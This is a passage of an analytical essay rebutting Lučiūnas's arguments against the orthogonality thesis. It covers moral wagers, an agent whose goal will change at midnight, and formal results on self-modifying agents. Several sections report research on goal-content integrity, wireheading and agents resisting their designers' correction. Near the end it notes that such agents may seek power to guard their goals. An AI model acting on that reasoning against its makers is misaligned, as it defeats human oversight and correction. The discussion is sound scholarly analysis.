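The figure of 5,940 assumes a common scale for paperclips and the objective goal. Philosophers who apply expected value to moral uncertainty need a similar assumption. Baker illustrates it with a person who has a credence of one third in Kant's ethics and two thirds in utilitarianism, and who could tell a lie to avoid a little awkwardness. If telling the truth scores 10 on Kant's view and 1 on the utilitarian one, and lying scores −100 and 2, the expected scores are 4 for the truth and −32 for the lie. The person should therefore tell the truth, even though lying scores higher on utilitarianism,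 the likelier theory. These scores are made up, but the calculation makes sense if both sets measure the strength of moral reasons on the same scale. It is much less clear what would put paperclips on the same scale as a goal whose content nobody knows.

Lučiūnas could say that $V$ might be arbitrarily large, but a larger $V$ may also call for a smaller credence. The economist Robin Hanson suggested something similar for a mugger who threatens enormous numbers of people, since very few people can ever be in a position to affect so many others. If the paperclip maker's credence in an objective goal worth $V$ paperclips is never more than 1/$V$, it can expect to gain at most half a paperclip by searching. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that lowering credences this way would make people absurdly pessimistic about global warming, because any success would affect billions or trillions of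 people over the coming centuries.

An agent might also not maximize expected utility. One commenter suggested a machine that chooses the action with the best median outcome. If it has a credence of 0.01 in an objective goal, its median result from searching is 30 fewer paperclips, whatever $V$ is. The commenter didn't expect anyone to build such a machine, but saw nothing inconsistent in it. Ignoring small probabilities is riskier. Branwen imagines a friend who treats any chance of 1 in 20 or less as zero. The friend would agree to roll a twenty-sided die in a game where he wins a penny on nineteen of the faces and loses everything he owns on the other. Hájek and Jackson report that philosophers still disagree about whether it is worse to let tiny chances of huge payoffs dictate one's choices or to refuse. Some philosophers therefore take small chances seriously, as Lučiūnas does, but that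 doesn't establish how much the objective goal is worth to a paperclip maker.

The possible objective goals also conflict. For every wager in favour of an action, one can invent an opposite wager against it, and Lučiūnas agreed that this defeats Pascal's original argument. He claimed, however, that an agent that has weighed all the wagers and counter-wagers is left with seeking power, because more power is always better. The commenter he was debating replied that the agent is left with the same goals and options as before, and that power still has drawbacks. A paperclip maker may well want power in order to make paperclips, but it would then weigh power against paperclips, as an agent with that goal would do anyway.

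### Why an objective goal might not move an agent

Lučiūnas considered the objection that even if an objective goal existed and an agent found it, the agent might have no reason to prefer it to its given goal. He answered that the objective goal is "preferred by definition". But the definition only makes it a goal that every rational agent *ought* to prefer. Whether a particular machine does prefer it depends on how the machine works. As a moral example, a commenter on the first post thought that nobody ought to torture children for thousands of years, but noted that this doesn't make it physically impossible or make every intelligent machine care about preventing it.

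Critics kept referring Lučiūnas to *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, an essay in which Yudkowsky argues that for any argument, some possible mind will not accept it. His reasoning is that a mind is a physical system, and accepting an argument is an event in it. If a transistor puts out +3 volts when the mind agrees, one could build an almost identical mind in which a little grey man climbs out from under the transistor at that moment and sets it to −3 volts. For the argument to convince every mind, something that nobody built into this one would have to appear and stop him. Yudkowsky concludes that the power to compel is a property of minds, not of arguments.

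Lučiūnas replied that this was an assumption, whereas the claim that a universally compelling argument is possible was not. A commenter compared the exchange to an argument about whether someone could make a website that works like Facebook but is red instead of blue. Nobody needs to build the site to see that it is possible, since only a few lines of code would change. The commenter admitted that the orthogonality thesis is far less simple, but thought the reasoning was similar.

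Yudkowsky's point doesn't refute the idea that there are objective moral facts, because, as the LessWrong post *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* notes, it applies equally to mathematics and science. Some possible minds reject arithmetic, but that doesn't make arithmetic false. The comparison doesn't help Lučiūnas, even though a very intelligent machine would surely accept arithmetic. A paperclip maker needs correct arithmetic to plan well, since it will order the wrong amount of steel if it gets its sums wrong. But it can understand an objective goal, ignore it, and make just as many paperclips as before, so its skill at planning gives it no comparable reason to change its goal.

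### The realist's wager

Philosophers have defended a similar wager about morality. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, argues that someone deciding which ethical theory to act on should reject any theory on which no action is better than another, however probable it is. Besides a theory's probability, the decision depends on how much better the theory's best option is than the average of the others. For a theory on which all actions are equal, that difference is zero, so the theory gives no reason to choose one action over another. Yudkowsky himself held a version of the wager in 1997 and applied it to superintelligence, according to the essay on Reducing Suffering.

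This is close to Lučiūnas's table with zeros on the right. William MacAskill objects in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) that Ross's principle conflicts with more plausible principles of rationality and leads to circular preferences. He also argues that nihilism, the view that nothing matters, is "infectious". If nihilism makes options incomparable instead of equally good, any credence in it can prevent the whole calculation from giving an answer, as the empty entries do in Lučiūnas's table.

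The blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses the wager in another argument against the orthogonality thesis, *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* (2023). He puts the odds of moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, at about 85%, and thinks a sufficiently intelligent AI would realize that pleasure is worth pursuing and pursue it. He adds that nothing matters if realism is false, so there is a decent chance that people should act as if it is true. But this is advice to people who care about what matters, and it doesn't make an AI any more likely to care.

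The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues against the wager in *Against the normative realist's wager* with a thought experiment. An angel called Martha, who knows whether there are irreducible facts about what people ought to do, offers you a deal. If there are such facts, she will give you a hundred dollars. If there aren't, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. Someone who makes the realist's wager and is 99% sure that nothing matters without such facts should accept, because the burning happens only if nothing matters, and the deal is worth a dollar in expectation. Carlsmith thinks it is a terrible deal, partly because things may well matter without such facts, but also because nihilism doesn't require indifference, and you would still not want to burn even if nothing mattered.

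He compares this to three tribes that build temples. Two build them for a god named Galumph, while the third no longer believes in the god but loves its temples. A sorcerer offers to add a few bricks to the believers' temples and burn all thousand of the third tribe's. Nobody in the third tribe thinks Galumph lives in its temples, so if the tribes consider only what protects Galumph, they will accept, even though the third tribe will lose everything it cares about.

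In his table, Lučiūnas treats the paperclip maker like the third tribe. The right-hand column is empty because it covers the case where no objective scale exists, but the machine wants paperclips either way. Carlsmith allows that the wager may be better than despair for people who would otherwise care about nothing. A machine that would otherwise care about nothing is also possible. It would search for an objective goal because its makers or its training had given it that goal, much like the machine that lives for the letter on Mount Everest.

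## An agent that knows its goal will change

The last version of Lučiūnas's argument doesn't depend on an objective goal. *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* describes a superintelligent agent whose final goal is to make cups. The agent knows that on New Year's Eve this goal will change to making paperclips, and the only thing it can do is start a paperclip factory. Lučiūnas asks when it will start the factory.

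Lučiūnas expects people who accept the orthogonality thesis to say the agent will start at midnight, because it won't care about paperclips until then. He thinks it will start at once. He takes his definition of intelligence from a LessWrong page, which describes it roughly as the ability to steer the future towards desired outcomes, and the agent already knows that it will desire paperclips from midnight on. He argues that an intelligent agent would therefore start now, even though its current final goal gives it no reason to. He concludes that intelligence and a final goal can conflict, which he thinks the thesis rules out.

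### When to start the factory

In the comments under *Alignment is not intelligent*, Lučiūnas gave a version in which the factory begins producing six hours after the agent starts it. The delay helps distinguish answers that are easy to confuse. Suppose it is noon on 31 December and the factory, once running, makes 100 paperclips an hour.

| The agent starts the factory at | First paperclips | Made before midnight | Made from midnight to noon |
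|---|---|---|---|
| noon (at once) | 18:00 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 18:00 | midnight | 0 | 1,200 |
| midnight | 06:00 | 0 | 600 |

An agent that judges plans by its current goal counts only cups. If starting the factory doesn't reduce the number of cups, all three plans yield the same number, so the agent is indifferent between them. If starting it means even one fewer cup, the agent never does so while it still wants cups. It has a reason to start the factory only after its goal changes at midnight.

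A different agent has a single goal that specifies a time: make cups before midnight and paperclips after. It starts the factory by 18:00. Starting at noon has no benefit because the 600 extra paperclips made that evening don't count, while waiting until midnight loses 600 paperclips that would count. If starting the factory means making one fewer cup, the agent also needs to know how many paperclips a cup is worth to it, and then it can calculate whether to start.

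An agent that judges plans by the goal it will have in the new year wants as many paperclips as possible, so it starts working toward them at once, no matter how many cups it gives up.

Lučiūnas put the question to three chatbots, and none of them gave his answer: ChatGPT and Gemini chose 18:00, and Claude chose midnight.

All of these agents can predict the factory's output equally well. They differ in what they count, so intelligence conflicts with a final goal here only if intelligence requires an agent to judge by its future goal. Lučiūnas thinks it does. He defined intelligence as the ability to pick actions that lead to better outcomes. He then asked a commenter whether to measure "better" with the current or the future utility function, and said he was sure that using the future one was more intelligent. The commenter answered, "The current one." Both answers fit the definition, because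 it doesn't set a standard for "better."

One commenter on *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* preferred to describe the agent as having the dated goal all along, like a machine with orders to make "grue" cups, where "grue" means green until 2025 and blue from then on. Such an agent has a production schedule, so it should get the paperclip factory ready in time. Lučiūnas asked how this would work if the future is unpredictable and "grue" might turn out to mean red. The commenter still saw no conflict with the thesis, and there is none. Lučiūnas's answer is correct for one agent of this kind. If its goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in existence after midnight, the evening's 600 count too, so it should start at noon. But that goal never changes, and it is one more that an intelligent agent could have.

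### Consistency over time

Another commenter thought the puzzle was flawed. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it maximizes expected utility. The commenter argued that an agent whose final goal can change arbitrarily isn't rational in this sense. It could instead have one consistent preference covering both periods, or regard itself as two agents. In the second case, the agent that wants cups ceases to exist at the end of the year, and would sacrifice the other's paperclips to make more cups before then.

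Lučiūnas asked how anyone could call an agent irrational because of a change it doesn't control. He also objected that the theorem assumes the agent knows every possible outcome and its probability. He suggested using robust decision-making instead, a method for finding plans that do reasonably well in many futures.

Lučiūnas is right that a change of goal needn't make an agent irrational. The conditions for rationality concern the preferences an agent has at one time, and it can meet them on 31 December and again, with different preferences, on 1 January. The change does expose it to bad trades. Before midnight it would trade its factory for one cup, and afterwards it might give a thousand cups to get it back. But the risk of bad trades doesn't settle which goal the agent should judge by before midnight. Robust decision-making doesn't settle it either, because it still needs a standard for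 what counts as doing well.

A third commenter pointed out that Lučiūnas's definition of intelligence includes the word "desired", and that the agent doesn't desire paperclips before New Year's Eve. Lučiūnas replied that it doesn't hate them either, and that once its goal changes it will be better to have some than none. The commenter answered that having some is better from the agent's future perspective but irrelevant from its current one. Lučiūnas's reply shows that the agent has no objection to starting a free factory now, but he needed to show that it has a reason to. If it had a reason, it would sometimes start the factory even if that meant losing a single cup.

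### Changing tastes and changing values

A commenter on *Alignment is not intelligent* gave two examples. In the first, you like helping others, but a genetic disorder gives you a 1% risk of one day becoming a violent psychopath who enjoys torturing them. You would avoid collecting information that the psychopath could use, such as people's weaknesses and addresses, and you would tell people to be suspicious if you ever contacted them. In the second, you hate chocolate but know that you will love it tomorrow. It makes sense to start collecting chocolate today, because you want to feel good on both days and only the means will change.

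Lučiūnas asked why the two cases should have different answers. In the first case, he recommended taking precautions against harming anyone, but also buying the instruments of torture in case the precautions didn't work. He added that if he knew he would become a psychopath on New Year's Eve, he would help people until then but wouldn't warn them, because it would later be in his interest for them to be vulnerable. This is consistent, but someone who cares about other people now would also want them to be safe after he changes.

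In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Pettigrew (2018) discusses a case much like the chocolate one. On Monday a friend offers to bring you ice cream on Friday. You prefer lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate on Fridays, so you should ask for chocolate. Pettigrew agrees that what you value hasn't changed, because you want the pleasure of eating ice cream on both days. His brother once refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then eat it, and he hated broccoli. This is funny because he was judging a future meal by his present taste.

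Pettigrew doesn't think this covers every case. One of his characters, Fernando, can sign a binding agreement that will send a tenth of his pension to charity once he retires. He now wants to sign, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Under Lučiūnas's rule, he clearly shouldn't sign. Pettigrew worries about any view that ignores what a person values now. He asks what it would mean to value something if you would happily change your values whenever that got you more of what you then wanted.

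He doesn't think present values should always decide either. In LSE's *Dementia decision making and changing selves*, he compares a person's selves at different times to a parish council or a family, and proposes merging their values, perhaps giving some selves more weight than others. Judging only by the current goal gives all the weight to the present self, while Lučiūnas's answer to the cups puzzle gives it all to a future self. The question is still in dispute. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, point out that decision theory assumed for most of its history that preferences stay the same.

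The orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on whether Pettigrew is right about people, because he asks what a rational person should do. A machine that gives its future self no weight may lack some kind of wisdom and still be an excellent planner, like Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays.

### Mysterious items and free baggage

Lučiūnas said he could prove that the future utility function is the right one to use. He argued that people who judge by the current one sort everything into valuable and not valuable, when they need a third category for things whose value they don't know yet. In one of his two examples, an airline offers a passenger free checked baggage. The passenger sees no use for it but takes it because it costs nothing and circumstances might change. In the other, a traveller with limited space in a backpack finds a mysterious item, which may be worth carrying to find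 out whether it is useful.

Both examples make sense, but they show the value of information and open options to somebody who already has a goal. Bostrom gives the usual definition of the value of information, which is how much better an agent can expect to do if it decides with the information than if it decides without it. Suppose the traveller thinks there is a 0.1 chance that the item is worth 50 to the journey and a 0.9 chance that it is worth nothing, and that carrying it costs 10. Taking it without knowing more has an expected value of

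$$0.1\times 50-10=-5$$

so the traveller should leave it behind. If a quick test would show whether it is useful, the traveller could carry it only when it is, which has an expected value of

$$0.1\times(50-10)=4$$

The test is therefore worth up to 4. The figure of 50 comes from what the traveller wants from the journey, and without it the traveller would have no reason to do the test. Lučiūnas anticipated the objection that this applies only to instrumental goals, and answered that there was no reason to assume so. But the calculation gives a reason, because the agent needs some goal to put a value on the answer.

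Lučiūnas put a similar argument to Gerardus Mercator, using the example of a newly built paperclip maker that doesn't yet understand what paperclip factories are for. He said it might recklessly destroy a few if it judged by its current utility function. Mercator agreed that it should be cautious, but distinguished between its utility function, which ranks states of the world, and its estimates of how well strategies would work. The machine would try to improve the estimates and keep the utility function. It can learn that factories are worth having for the paperclips they make without changing its final goal.

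Lučiūnas also listed four outcomes for a paperclip maker that knows it will start pursuing happiness in a week.

| | It has paperclips | It has happiness |
|---|---|---|
| It wants paperclips | better | worse |
| It wants happiness | worse | better |

He thought an intelligent agent would work towards both of the better outcomes if they didn't conflict. But an agent that wants paperclips now, and judges outcomes by that goal, prefers everything in the left-hand column to everything in the right. The table ranks outcomes as an agent would if it cared about getting whatever it wanted at the time. Such an agent could also do well by changing what it wants.

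### Agents that can rewrite their goals

The commenter with the chocolate example eventually suggested thinking about actual code, such as a program that evaluates its options, picks the one that leads to the most cups, and chooses at random if there is a tie. Learning that somebody will replace this code at midnight doesn't change the predicted number of cups, so it doesn't affect what the program does. The commenter suspected that Lučiūnas was imagining a different program, which has a variable called "utility" and does whatever will maximize it. Lučiūnas replied that his argument was philosophical and not about code. Returning to the objective goal, he added that the program that counts cups isn't intelligent, because a smarter one would notice that there might be something much more important than cups.

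Computer scientists have studied both kinds of program. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent that at every step acts on the world and can also choose the utility function it will have at the next step. Each utility function gives a number between 0 and 1 to the history so far. Let $u_t$ be the agent's utility function at step $t$, let $h_k$ be the history up to step $k$, and let $\gamma$ again be how much utility counts if it comes one step later. What they call a hedonistic agent judges each part of the future by the utility function it will have by then:

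$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]$$

A realistic agent judges the whole future by its current utility function, and correctly predicts that its future self will act on whatever goal it has then:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]$$

Lučiūnas told Mercator that an agent should judge an outcome by the utility function it will have when that outcome occurs, which is the hedonistic rule.

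Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent does best by giving itself a utility function that assigns 1 to everything. Its total is then $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is the maximum because no term can be larger. Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility to 1 permanently, after which it no longer needs to win. If a hedonistic agent in the cups puzzle could edit itself, it would skip the factory and make itself content with whatever exists. The proof doesn't settle whether it would then seek power to stop anyone from changing it back, or not care whether somebody switches it off. Lučiūnas avoids this result by saying that the agent in his puzzle can't control its goal, but the result would apply to a superintelligence that could rewrite its own code.

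The theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal plan, any new way of choosing actions it adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function. It may rewrite its code to run faster, for example, but it won't make itself worse at pursuing the original goal. The realistic chess program leaves the bug alone because using it would lead to fewer wins. Hibbard had already shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that such an agent won't modify its utility function, assuming it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues removed that assumption. They also describe an "ignorant" agent, which judges by its current goal but overlooks how self-modification affects its later actions. This agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage itself by accident.

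The theorem for realistic agents is close to a tautology, as the paper nearly concedes, but it is useful here because it describes an agent that plans perfectly, knows it could change its goal, and keeps the goal it has. The proof doesn't depend on what the goal is, so it also applies to an agent whose goal is to make cups. The model is idealized and covers only changes that the agent makes itself, whereas in Lučiūnas's puzzle the change comes from outside.

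Bostrom's argument for "goal-content integrity" covers changes that come from outside the agent. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goal if it still has that goal later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent alterations. Mercator applied this to a case that Lučiūnas had given him, a paperclip maximizer that will become a paperclip minimizer in a year and has to make a decision that takes two years to carry out. Mercator expected it to decide as a maximizer, and then to destroy itself after 0.99 years or build a successor that still wanted paperclips. Bostrom allows exceptions where an agent's present goal gives it a reason to change that goal. It might adopt a new goal so that others will trust it, or drop part of a complicated goal that takes too much space to store.

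Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject Bostrom's argument. They say an agent that gives up its goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because by the time it fails, it no longer has that goal. A commenter on the LessWrong post of the same title, which announced the paper, replied with one of the paper's examples, slightly simplified. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. If she doesn't press it, she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and fails to do something necessary to get one. This reply seems right if having a goal means wanting the outcome itself. Even if Southan and colleagues are correct, they show only that instrumental rationality permits an agent to drop its goal, whereas Lučiūnas needs it to require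 the agent to serve its next goal.

### An agent that only suspects a change

The cups agent knows exactly what will happen and when. Lučiūnas claims more broadly that no agent can be certain its final goal won't change. He argues that this creates a dilemma, because an agent that ignores the possibility isn't really intelligent and one that takes it into account isn't really aligned with its goal.

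But an agent can take a change into account by guarding against it. Suppose the cups agent expects to make 1,000 cups next year if it keeps its goal and none if it loses it, and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing it. It expects 900 cups on average, so it should be willing to give up as many as 100 for a safeguard that removes the risk. If no safeguard exists, it can make more of its cups before its goal might change. The agent would do either of these things because it wants cups.

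Lučiūnas argued that pursuing the current goal ensures good results in one future, while preparing for every goal ensures good results in many more. He counted futures without considering how likely each one is. If the remaining 0.1 of the agent's credence is split equally among a thousand other goals, each gets 0.0001, while cups still have 0.9. Even an agent that wanted to satisfy whatever goal it ended up with would have good reason to spend much of its effort on cups. It would prepare for other goals only where doing so took little effort or helped with many of them at once.

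An agent may need power to guard its goal, and the people most likely to change that goal are its makers. According to Everitt and colleagues, one drawback of realistic agents is that they will resist their designers' attempts to correct a badly specified initial utility function.
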